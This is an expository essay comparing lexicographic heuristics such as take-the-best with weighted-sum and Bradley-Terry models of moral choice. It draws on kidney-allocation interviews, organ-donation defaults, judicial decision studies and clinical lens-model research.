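# Fast-and-frugal heuristics in moral judgment, and what a model learned from choices alone can recover

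## Cues, stopping rules and weighted sums

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores some of the available information. Interest in such rules goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and knowledge usually settle for an option that is good enough. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, built on Simon's idea. He and his colleagues study what they call fast-and-frugal heuristics, which use few pieces of information and are precise enough to run as a computer program. Gigerenzer holds that much moral behaviour follows such rules.

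Other researchers model people's moral judgments, typically by showing a person a series of choices, recording the answers and fitting a simple mathematical formula to them. The person may have been using a shortcut, and their own explanation may be missing, incomplete or changing. Whether the formula can still capture the shortcut depends on which shortcut it was and on what "capture" means.

### Two patients and one kidney

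Several research groups have used kidney allocation as a test case. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twenty members of the US public about which of two patients should get a kidney, and why. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses those interviews to program simulated decision-makers, which choose between patients on four features: dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list and crimes committed.

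A cue is any feature of an option that a decision can use. The example keeps the four features and reduces each to a yes-or-no cue. A "yes" always counts in the patient's favour.

| Patient | Has dependents | Long wait | Large gain in life years | No criminal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes |

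Yes-or-no cues are cruder than a medical file, but some people simplify the details in the same way themselves. Three interviewees considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four counted waiting time only once it reached the range of five to ten years, which the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis.

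Ruth is a hypothetical member of a hospital committee. She considers dependents most important, followed by waiting time, life years and criminal record. She has to choose between A and B, and later between C and D. Her choices depend on how she uses this ranking.

She might use take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed this rule as a model of how people guess at facts they do not know, such as which of two cities is larger. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, break it into three parts:

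- **Search rule:** go through the cues in a fixed order.
- **Stopping rule:** stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
- **Decision rule:** choose the option with the better value on that cue. If the cues run out, choose at random.

With A and B, Ruth looks at dependents, sees that A has them and B does not, and stops. A gets the kidney. With C and D she does the same, and C gets the kidney, although D is better on all three of the remaining cues. If both patients had dependents, that cue would not have discriminated between them, and she would have looked next at the waiting list.

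Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule, so named because dictionaries order words by the first letter that differs. A higher-ranked cue decides alone, and lower-ranked cues only break ties. One variant, the lexicographic semiorder, ignores differences below some threshold, so it needs cues with more than two values. For example, one interviewee noticed that one patient had waited two years longer than the other, called that difference small, and based the choice on life years instead.

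Tallying has no order of cues and no early stop. Ruth counts each patient's yeses and picks the patient with more. A still beats B, by 3 to 2, but D now beats C, by 3 to 1. The two rules also disagree in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's own illustration. One of their imaginary cities has the most trustworthy sign of a large population and two positive signs in all, while its rival has three. Someone using take-the-best would guess that the first city is larger, and someone tallying would guess the rival.

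A weighted sum keeps the ranking but lets every cue count. Say Ruth gives the four cues weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. For a pair of options the rule comes down to the sign of one number,

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + w₃Δx₃ + w₄Δx₄,

where each w is a weight and each Δx is the difference between the two patients on that cue (1, 0 or −1 here). For A against B this gives 4 + 3 − 2 + 0 = 5, which is above zero, so A gets the kidney. For C against D it gives 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the kidney goes to D. Dependents still count for more than anything else, but the other three cues together outweigh them. A rule that allows this is compensatory, and take-the-best, which does not, is noncompensatory.

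The weighted sum and the tally give the same answers on these two pairs, but they can differ. Without D's long wait, the weighted sum favours C by 4 to 3, while the tally still favours D by 2 to 1. If Ruth's weights were instead 8, 4, 2 and 1, C would beat D by 8 to 7 in the original pair. Each of these weights exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. Such weights are called noncompensatory, and with them a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues always leads to the same choice as take-the-best.

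Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* describes a condition, called cumulative dominance, that explains why the strategies don't disagree on A and B. When the cues are added up in order of importance, A's running lead over B is 1, 2, 1, 1. If the lead never drops below zero and is above zero at least once, take-the-best and any weighted sum with positive weights that decrease in that order must pick the same patient. Tallying either picks that patient too or finds a tie. C's lead over D is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Researchers call a pair like C and D a diagnostic item because competing strategies predict different answers on it.

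A fast-and-frugal tree judges one case at a time through a chain of yes-or-no questions, any of which can end in a decision. Each question checks one cue, so a tree with m cues has m + 1 exits, one at each question except the last, which has two. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model of London magistrates in which defendants get bail only if the answers to all three questions favor them.

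Ruth could use a tree to sort patients into high and ordinary priority and give the kidney to whichever patient comes out higher. Suppose hers runs like this:

1. Dependents? If no, ordinary priority. If yes, go on.
2. Long wait? If yes, high priority. If no, go on.
3. Large gain in life years? If no, ordinary priority. If yes, go on.
4. No criminal record? If yes, high priority. If no, ordinary priority.

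A leaves the tree at the second question with high priority, and B leaves at the first with ordinary priority, so A gets the kidney once more. But D also leaves at the first question with ordinary priority, and C gets the same result at the third. Ruth has no decision between them, because a tree with two outcomes is too coarse to rank every pair. Moving the exits would not help her. Four cues in a fixed order allow eight arrangements of exits (2 to the power m − 1, in general), and all eight leave C and D tied, provided that a yes never counts against a patient. If a yes on dependents leads straight to high priority, both patients get high priority, and if a no leads straight to ordinary priority, both get ordinary priority.

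Real people are less regular than any of this. They sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, so a researcher who fits a rule to choices also needs an error model, an assumption about how often, and where, people depart from their own rule. The most common choice for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability along a smooth S-shaped curve:

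P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Ruth would choose A over B about 99 per cent of the time, and C over D about 12 per cent of the time. Doubling all the weights would leave her favourite in each pair the same but lower C's chance to about 2 per cent. The weights in a Bradley-Terry model therefore reflect both what Ruth cares about, through their proportions, and how consistent she is, through their overall size.

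### Where the order of cues comes from

Ruth's ranking came from nowhere in particular. In the original version of take-the-best the order had a definite source, which was cue validity. The validity of a cue is the number of right inferences it leads to, divided by all the inferences in which it discriminates:

v = C / (C + W),

with C for correct and W for wrong. Gigerenzer and Goldstein worked this out for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. One cue was whether a city had a team in the top football league. It discriminated in 30 per cent of the pairs, or roughly a thousand, and in 87 per cent of those the city with the team was the larger one. Its validity is therefore 0.87. Being the national capital had a perfect validity of 1.00 but discriminated in only 2 per cent of pairs, so a cue can have the highest validity and hardly ever settle anything.

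Each of those counts depends on population figures, which show whether an inference about the larger city was right. Kidney allocation decisions usually can't be checked this way. Cousins and colleagues describe kidney allocation as a domain with no "ground truth", and the interviews support this description. Two interviewees chose different patients from the same pair. One decided by the years of life to be gained, while the other felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list.

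Some of the cues are factual. Doctors can check a forecast of life years against how long patients actually live, and they could compute the validity of, say, age as a cue to survival. But this only helps someone who has already decided that survival should settle the moral question, which is what people disagree about. Even if moral questions have correct answers, nobody has a list of them to check the cues against.

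In a moral choice, the order of cues has to express importance, meaning what the person thinks should count first. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have used lexicographic models mainly for preferences, where accuracy is hard to define, but have studied take-the-best largely as a rule for inferences, where they can score its accuracy. Much of its reputation rests on those scores, which matched or beat those of multiple regression at guessing city sizes. That record doesn't carry over to a moral version of the rule. Because the order of cues depends on what Ruth thinks is important rather than on facts about kidneys, a researcher has to infer it from what she does or ask her.

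### Choices, traces and stated reasons

Pairwise comparisons, which ask a person to choose one of two options, are the easiest evidence to collect. They give the researcher a list of pairs and the person's choice in each. Cousins and colleagues, for example, took the kidney choices of 55 people from two earlier studies and fitted their models to each person separately. If Ruth's list contains only pairs like A and B, take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum will fit it equally well.

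Process data, such as response times or the order in which a person looks things up, are evidence of how the person made a choice. An experimenter could hide the four cues behind boxes on a screen and let Ruth open them one by one. If she opened the two boxes for dependents and picked C without opening the rest, it would be hard to believe that she had tallied the cues. Opening every box would be weaker evidence that she had used every cue, because she could have ignored what was in some of them.

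The interviews are full of stated reasons, which are what people say about why or how they chose. One participant called years of life the "number one priority" and said that dependents mattered only if the patients were close on that, which describes a lexicographic semiorder. Another gave one patient three points and the other two, which sounds like tallying, but then added that dependents and life years weighed more, which sounds like a weighted sum. People do not always describe a single rule, and their descriptions may not match what they did.

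### Three things a model might recover

The least demanding aim is to predict choices, such as which patient Ruth will pick from a pair she has not yet seen. Any formula that predicts well will do, even if it doesn't resemble how she decides. Wang and colleagues call models with only this purpose "as-if" models, and contrast them with process models, which also specify the steps from information to decision.

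Recovering those steps is a separate aim, which means finding out which cues Ruth looked at, in what order, where she stopped and whether she added anything up. If Ruth uses take-the-best without slips, a weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 will predict every choice she makes among such patients. It is still wrong as an account of her thinking, because she settled the case of C and D on one cue and the sum uses all four. Whether that is a defect depends on the use. Cousins and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough for an online recommender system, but in healthcare or criminal sentencing they want the model to follow the person's own process.

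Even a perfect record of the steps would leave out Ruth's reasons. Among the interviewees who cared about waiting time, some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered or been on dialysis, and others thought it fair that those who had waited longest should go first. Two people could put waiting time at the top, stop there, and agree on every pair that the four cues can describe. They might still disagree about a patient who had spent years on dialysis before joining the list, because someone moved by suffering would count those years and someone moved by fairness in the queue might not. A researcher could not predict this disagreement even from ten thousand of their choices between patients like A, B, C and D.

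## The view that moral judgment runs on simple rules that stop early

Most of the other rules in Gigerenzer's account of morality are simpler than take-the-best. In *Moral Satisficing*, Gigerenzer (2010) argues that much moral behaviour comes from heuristics that people also use for non-moral matters. He calls this moral satisficing, after Simon's word for settling for what is good enough.

Gigerenzer criticizes the calculus of expectation, which he traces to Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. It multiplies the value of each possible consequence by its probability, adds up the products and picks the action with the highest total. Gigerenzer grants that this works in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where people know every option, consequence and probability, but he thinks people rarely know all this when they face a moral problem. He also rejects the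 view that they should then get as close to the full calculation as they can. He relies on a theorem from economics, the theory of the second best. If one of the conditions for an optimum fails, satisfying more of the others need not improve the outcome. That removes a reason for preferring the longer calculation, though it doesn't show that any particular shortcut does better.

### General rules in particular settings

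Gigerenzer offers four heuristics as a starting point. People leave a default as it is, do what most of their peers do, divide a resource equally, and treat a partner kindly at first and then copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat). None of these rules refers to harm or rights. He avoids the phrase "moral heuristics" because he thinks the same rule applies to both moral issues and matters of taste, and because the boundary between the two changes over time. For example, smoking near other people was once a matter of taste.

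Gigerenzer's evidence on defaults covers both moral and non-moral choices. When the German town of Schönau made green electricity the default, almost everyone stayed with it, although nearly half the citizens had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where conventional power was the default, about 1 per cent switched to green. Car insurance, which few people regard as a moral issue, shows a similar pattern. Drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could choose between a full right to sue and a cheaper policy that restricted it. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 79 per cent bought it. In New Jersey, where the restricted policy was the default, 30 per cent bought the full right. These figures describe populations, and a researcher who wants to model one person would also need to know whether the people who follow defaults on moral matters are the same people who follow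 them elsewhere. Gigerenzer admits that nobody knows this.

A rule's effects also depend on where people use it. Gigerenzer gives the example of parents who split their time equally each day among the children at home. Suppose there are three children, born three years apart, and each leaves at eighteen. The eldest has the parents alone for three years, shares them with one sibling for three and with two siblings for twelve, and so gets 3 + 1.5 + 4 = 8.5 years of parental time. The youngest gets the same amount in reverse order. The middle child never has the parents alone and gets 1.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 7. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the parents cared less about the middle child, even though they split their time equally every day.

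Gigerenzer thinks that people, unlike the parents, often can't state the rule they are using. *We Know More Than We Can Tell* (Gigerenzer, 2023), the opening chapter of his book on intuition, defines an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, comes to mind quickly and has an unconscious rationale. Native speakers of English hear at once that "I could not agree to you" is wrong, but many could not name the rule it breaks. *Moral Intuition* (Gigerenzer, 2023), the book's chapter on morality, adds that deliberation and intuition influence each other. A judgment that someone once reasoned out may become automatic, and people may invent a justification for an intuition afterwards.

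If that is right, a person's explanation can be missing or mistaken while the rule stays stable. Gigerenzer therefore tells researchers to analyse behaviour as well as verbal reports, which favours learning from choices. He also tells them to study groups as well as isolated individuals, and natural settings as well as hypothetical problems, which is harder to do with pairwise comparisons. When Ruth compares two imaginary patients alone at a screen, she has no peers to imitate and no default to accept. Her answers might show that she puts dependents before waiting time, but they would be a poor guide to how she votes in a committee where everyone else has already voted for the patient she would not have chosen.

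### The organ-donor default

Gigerenzer's main example is organ donation. About 28 per cent of Americans and 12 per cent of Germans had signed a donor card, while 99.9 per cent of people in France and Austria counted as potential donors. His European figures come from a 2003 comparison by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. Rates ranged from about 4 per cent in Denmark to 28 per cent in the Netherlands in the four countries where people had to opt in, and from 86 per cent in Sweden to almost 100 per cent in the seven where people were potential donors unless they opted out.

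Differences in character or knowledge don't explain this well. In a survey, 69 per cent of Danes and 81 per cent of Swedes said they would be willing to donate, a much smaller gap than that between 4 and 86 per cent. The Netherlands sent out more than 12 million letters to inform a population of about 16 million, with practically no effect. Gigerenzer proposes that most people in all these countries follow the same rule, "If there is a default, do nothing about it", and that the countries differ because their legal defaults do. *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2012) adds that the rule makes sense when the people who set the default share the values of those who follow it, or when the consequences of a choice are hard to foresee.

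The country figures are weaker evidence than they look. An opt-out country counts everyone who has not filed an objection as a potential donor, including people who have never thought about it. Many of the people in the 99.9 per cent therefore made no decision for a theory of decision-making to explain. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins complains that well-known writers misread the comparison, and quotes one who presents the figures as the share of people willing to donate. Actual donations differ far less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raises them from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, about 16 per cent, and Gigerenzer cites a later estimate of 25 to 30 per cent. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many.

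Johnson and Goldstein's experiment is more useful because everyone in it had to respond. They asked 161 people online to imagine having just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and 42 per cent chose to be donors. Another group read that residents were donors unless they withdrew, and 82 per cent stayed donors. A third group had no default, and 79 per cent chose to donate. Changing one's status took only a mouse click, so physical effort can hardly explain the gap.

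If everyone had followed the default heuristic, the first two figures would have been 0 and 100 per cent. A mixture of people could produce the actual figures. Suppose 40 per cent accept whatever the default is, the other 60 per cent decide on the merits, and 70 per cent of those choose to donate. Then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent become donors under opt-in, and 42 + 40 = 82 per cent under opt-out.

A weighted model can produce the same figures. If everyone starts with a score of 0.6 in favour of donating, with 0.92 added when donating is the default and subtracted when not donating is the default, the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model also gives 82 and 42 per cent. In this model, people weigh the default alongside other considerations instead of stopping at it. The group without a default should help distinguish the two accounts. The mixture predicts 70 per cent for that group and the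 weighted model about 65, while the observed figure was 79. The mixture is closer, but the groups averaged only 54 people, and a slightly more flexible weighted model would fit all three figures exactly.

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why defaults affect choices: people may take the default as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort and unpleasantness of deciding, or feel that leaving the status quo involves a loss. Only the wish to avoid deciding looks much like a rule that stops at the first cue, since someone could weigh a recommendation or a loss against other things.

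### Accuracy and the missing answer key

Much of the wider case for heuristics rests on comparisons of accuracy. Take-the-best kept up with multiple regression in an early test on German cities, and the result held for other material. In *How good are simple heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the strategies on twenty real data sets. Each strategy learned from half of a data set and then predicted the other half. Take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, tallying 69 per cent and multiple regression 68 per cent. On the half used for learning, regression was more accurate than take-the-best, at 77 per cent to 75. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, while regression used all the available cues, 7.7 on average.

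The reversal occurs because regression estimates a weight for every cue, and with limited data some of those estimates are badly off. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues, so it has less to get wrong, though its picture is cruder. (It can even be derived as a limiting case of Bayesian regression.) Gigerenzer and Sturm report an extreme example from finance, in which splitting money equally among the available funds did about as well as fourteen optimising methods that had ten years of stock data to learn from. With fifty funds, the standard optimising method would need about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split. They don't claim that heuristics always do better. Take-the-best suits problems in which some cues are much more valid than others and the cues overlap, while tallying suits problems in which the cues are about equally valid and overlap little.

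All of these contests require known correct answers, which moral choices like Ruth's usually lack. Fried, in *moral heuristics and the means/end distinction*, raises a deeper difficulty. A shortcut is a means to an end, and it is often unclear whether a moral intuition is a shortcut to a principle or the principle itself. If Ruth puts dependents first because she believes children have the first claim on help, her ranking is a principle rather than an approximation of some longer calculation, so it can't be scored against one.

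In *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?*, Gigerenzer (2008) calls heuristics "explanations of actual behavior" rather than normative ideals, though he thinks their existence raises normative questions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a reply in the same volume that heuristics sometimes lead to moral error.

Part of the accuracy argument does apply to the researcher, who can check a prediction of Ruth's next choice against the choice she makes. With only a few dozen of her past choices to learn from, a model that estimates just an order of cues might predict her next choice better than one that estimates every weight, even if Ruth does weigh everything. So when a lexicographic model predicts better, the reason may be the small amount of data.

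### Heuristics against weighted rivals

The main objection to Gigerenzer's moral theory is that many of its examples are one-line rules, and few have been tested against models that weigh several factors. One example is his account of American teenagers who publicly vow to abstain from sex before marriage. A study found that they were just as likely to have premarital sex as teenagers who took no vow. Gigerenzer explains this by imitation, with teenagers copying their friends both in taking the vow and in having sex. This explanation rules out very little unless someone measures beforehand what the friends are doing.

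Rules can also conflict. In a 2006 rerun of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger electric shocks, 70 per cent were willing to go on past 150 volts. When participants first saw another person refuse at 90 volts, 63 per cent were still willing. Gigerenzer suggests that "follow the authority" and "imitate your peers" conflict here, but he gives no rule for choosing between them. A weighted sum would give the authority a large weight and the peer a small one. The seven-point drop is consistent with those weights, although with a few dozen participants in each condition it could easily be chance. Gigerenzer acknowledges that his examples don't yet amount to a systematic theory of social environments.

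A better test compares how well a heuristic and a weighted model predict the same decisions. A 2003 study by Mandeep Dhami did this with real bail decisions by magistrates in London. It used the matching heuristic, a relative of take-the-best that judges one case at a time. The heuristic checks cues in order for a critical value, one that points towards the harsher decision. It stops at the first it finds and predicts that decision. If it reaches its limit on the number of cues without finding one, it predicts the lenient decision. In the model for one court, the cues were whether the prosecution, an earlier court or the police had already requested or imposed something stricter than unconditional bail. The heuristic predicted the magistrates' decisions better than a weighted model that used all the cues.

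This is a very good example for a theory of moral shortcuts, since the decisions were real and a defendant's liberty depended on them. But the psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair. Dhami's method used whatever number of cues gave the heuristic its best results, while the weighted model had to use them all, which gave the heuristic an extra free parameter.

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tried to fix this with 639 closed cases from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one index of severity and split it at the median, so that guessing would be right half the time. In each of fifty runs, they built the models on a random half of the cases and tested them on the rest. They also let the fitting procedure determine how many cues the weighted model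 used.

The heuristic checks each cue for only one critical value, which the modeller has to choose. Suppose a court severely punishes 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's method would make "male" the critical value, because more men than women receive severe sentences. Choosing by proportion would make it "female", because 90 per cent of women receive them, compared with 75 per cent of men. In the traffic cases, switching from totals to proportions raised the heuristic's accuracy from 57 to 61 per cent.

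When both models were at their best, the weighted model predicted slightly better than the heuristic, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Dhami's result did not replicate. The heuristic still did well given that it used fewer than two cues on average, compared with six to nine for the weighted model when its number of cues was not restricted. The heuristic can therefore predict the judges' decisions from little information. This does not show that the judges themselves used so little, especially since both models were only about ten percentage points better than chance.

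One judge gave above-median punishments to 89 per cent of Arab defendants who stayed away from court, compared with 46 per cent of Arab defendants who came, 45 per cent of Jewish defendants who came and 49 per cent of Jewish defendants who stayed away. Neither model in its plain form was designed to find this pattern. The matching heuristic stops at the first critical value, so it can't express a rule that is harsh only when two facts occur together. Leiser and Schatzberg had to find the combination first and then add it as a separate cue. They also wanted to compare their models with the judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

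In *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics* (2009), Coenen and Marewski asked participants which of two companies had behaved more fairly in dealing with the consequences of the financial crisis. They tested a weighted sum, tallying and a lexicographic rule, and each predicted the choices of most participants better than chance. This suggests that moral judgments can be modelled formally, but it doesn't support early stopping in particular. For all three strategies to beat chance for most people, they must often pick the same company, even though they work differently.

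The kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues give more detail about how people decide, but they are a weaker test of this view. Some participants described cut-offs, which fit Gigerenzer's view at least when people use them to dismiss a small difference and move on to the next cue. Others counted points, which is also a heuristic but doesn't stop early. The interviewers' diagram of these strategies includes only the participants whose strategies they could clearly express as decision rules, so it can't be used to estimate how common such rules are. The evidence also consists entirely of participants' descriptions of how they decide, and on Gigerenzer's own theory people may get these wrong.

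Evidence from outside morality suggests that the kidney task itself might encourage weighing. Gigerenzer and Sturm cite a review of 45 studies that traced how people looked up information when choosing anything from apartments to contraceptive pills. The review found overwhelming evidence for noncompensatory strategies, and found evidence for weighting and adding only in tasks with few options and few attributes. The kidney task is of that kind, with two patients compared on four features. A real allocation decision might involve a long waiting list and much more information about each patient, so someone who weighs everything in the experiment may well take shortcuts at work.

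### Values that people refuse to trade

Moral judgments look most lexicographic when they concern what the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called protected values in 1997. People say they would not trade these values for anything else, especially money. For example, someone might say that no economic gain could justify destroying an ancient forest. Such a value comes first in a lexicographic order. A weighted sum can't fully reproduce this if money is one of the lower cues, because a large enough amount would always outweigh the forest.

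Philip Tetlock, who calls the same thing sacred values, found that people care about how others reach such decisions. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned the administrator who chose the other needs, and they thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two children's lives, they thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time. So people sometimes expect a good person to stop early, which gives them a reason to say "never" even if they privately weigh the trade-offs.

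Some people with protected values seem to weigh the costs. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave way on these values when the harm was small or unlikely, or when they had been asked to think of counterexamples. The ranking is therefore only nearly lexicographic. A threshold, as in a lexicographic semiorder, would account for part of this flexibility.

Moral judgments also depend on whether people see the options separately or together. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, asked people to rate policies that did harm to prevent a greater harm, and policies that let the greater harm happen. When people rated a policy by itself, their approval of doing harm depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules against it. When they rated both policies together, their approval depended on the total harm,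 and no longer on whether a policy did the harm or allowed it. Pairwise comparisons always show the options together, so they may lead people to weigh harms more than they would when judging a single case.

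## The view that a weighted sum of features is enough

Someone who only wants to predict which patient Ruth will pick next doesn't need to know whether she stops before considering every cue. They can record her choices, fit a weight to each cue, and use the weighted total to predict her next choice. The argument for this approach predates models of moral choice and comes from psychologists studying how clinicians turn test scores into diagnoses.

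### Formulas for clinical judges

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed to control the information a judge receives, record the judgment, and look for a formula that predicts the judgment from the information. The simplest candidate was a weighted sum. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they share a chemical formula, but their crystal structures differ. Similarly, a formula can match a judge's output without showing how the judge arrived at it.

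Hoffman used algebra to show that we can't tell from a judge's ratings which of two equivalent calculations the judge performs. If X + Y predicts the ratings and is never negative, then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two expressions are equal. He accepted this because he thought a scientific model didn't have to resemble anything inside the person.

Hoffman's weighted sums fitted well. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and rated the same people again several days later. The reliability of these ratings was 0.88, while a weighted sum of the nine items correlated with them at 0.95, so the formula matched the judge more closely than the judge's two attempts matched each other. For another judge the figures were 0.84 and 0.83. Even after Hoffman allowed for that judge's inconsistency, the sum left about 18 per cent of the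 variation unexplained, which some other kind of rule might account for.

Hoffman also tried a more complicated formula. A counselling psychologist who judged people's sociability from eight personality scores said that some scores mattered only in pairs and that scores near the average hardly mattered. A model built to this description correlated with the psychologist's judgments at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman stressed that this was a single case, and his formula may have translated the description badly.

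### Models that beat the judge

A formula can also be more accurate than the person it imitates. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's judgments, without using the patients' real diagnoses. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that 26 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The models were generally still more accurate when Goldberg fitted them to a small set of cases and tested both models and psychologists on new ones.

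The reason is that the model is consistent. The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as seeing an outcome through a "lens" of cues, and the equation that later researchers derived from this picture splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the outcome. Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcome, Rₛ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the judgments, and G measures how closely those two sums agree. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it is positive when the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum misses. The model of the judge is the sum that best predicts the judgments, and its accuracy is G·Rₑ. If C is zero, the judge's own accuracy is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and Rₛ is below 1 unless a weighted sum predicts the judgments perfectly.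 The judge can therefore be more accurate than the model only if the judge's departures from it are correlated with the outcome.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled five decades of such studies, covering 259 task environments from 78 papers. They found that people were fairly accurate on average, and about equally accurate in noisy and predictable settings. They also examined when replacing a judge with a model is likely to be worthwhile. A later review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argues that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar flaws, which may have biased their estimates.

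Dawes knew of one published exception. Bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74 per cent of the time, while models of the officers were right 72 per cent of the time. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios used as features had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. So whether a weighted sum was good enough depended partly on how the features were scaled.

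Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tested whether the judges' weights mattered. They replaced those weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, and then with equal ones. The table shows the correlations Dawes reports with the real outcome for four predictions about people.

| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
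| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the judges' own or better, and equal weights did better still. Changing the weights changes the predictions little, as long as every cue keeps its direction. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

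A model with roughly the right weights will predict Ruth's choices nearly as well as one with exactly the right weights. This also makes it hard to learn from the weights what she cares about, since quite different ones could have predicted her choices almost as well.

The claim that models beat judges is harder to apply to morality, where there is usually no outcome to score them against. A model of Ruth would always give the same answer to the same case, and if her departures from it are slips, it may represent her views better than her next answer does. But she may depart from it because she has noticed something that the four cues leave out. In a clinic, the term C would detect this, but without an outcome, nobody can calculate it for Ruth's choices.

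### Why weighted sums fit so well

Dawes thought people were good at choosing cues and bad at combining them. The cues they choose usually have a clear direction, meaning that more of the feature counts in an option's favour whatever the other features are. As a result, many rules agree when one patient dominates another, that is, when the first is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Take-the-best, tallying and any sum with positive weights all pick the dominant patient.

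Dominance is common when there are few cues. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 kinds of patient and 120 different pairs. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, calculate that one option dominates in 54 per cent of those pairs, or 65. Another 45 pairs have only cumulative dominance, but take-the-best and Ruth's weighted sum still agree on them. If Ruth uses take-the-best, a sum with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the opposite choice to hers on three of the remaining ten pairs, including C against D, and a tie on five.

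Hogarth and Karelaia also examined the 20 data sets on which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein had tested take-the-best. In about two-thirds of the pairs (the share ranged from 39 to 96 per cent), one option dominated or the two had identical cues, so the simple rules could not differ. A deliberately naive rule, which picks the dominant option if there is one and otherwise guesses, came within three or four percentage points of take-the-best in predicting new cases. Much of any rule's success on such data comes from pairs that almost any sensible rule would get right.

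Şimşek measured the agreement in 51 data sets from fields including medicine, sport and transport. When the cues were yes-or-no, the first cue on which two options differed pointed to the same choice as the full linear rule in 93 per cent of pairs on average. With the original numerical cues, the figure was 83 per cent. Most of the agreement came from the cue values of the paired options rather than from steep weights, since on average only 17 per cent of the yes-or-no models had noncompensatory weights.

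None of these data sets consists of moral choices, and the share of easy pairs depends on who chooses the pairs. A hospital might rarely have to compare two patients like C and D, but an experimenter can fill a questionnaire with such pairs. A weighted sum with the wrong weights makes its mistakes where the considerations conflict, and those may be the cases that people most want a moral model to get right.

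Noise hides the remaining differences. Suppose Ruth answers all 120 pairs using take-the-best, without slips. The sum with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, guessing on ties, would predict about 95 per cent of her answers, and the correct rule would predict all of them. If she gave the opposite answer in a random quarter of cases, the sum would predict about 73 per cent and the correct rule about 75. Hogarth and Karelaia found the same pattern when they added noise to the outcomes that simple rules had to predict. When noncompensatory weights determined the outcomes and there was no noise, take-the-best scored 91 per cent and the naive dominance rule scored 70. With moderate noise the gap was usually no more than five points, and with heavy noise every rule was close to guessing.

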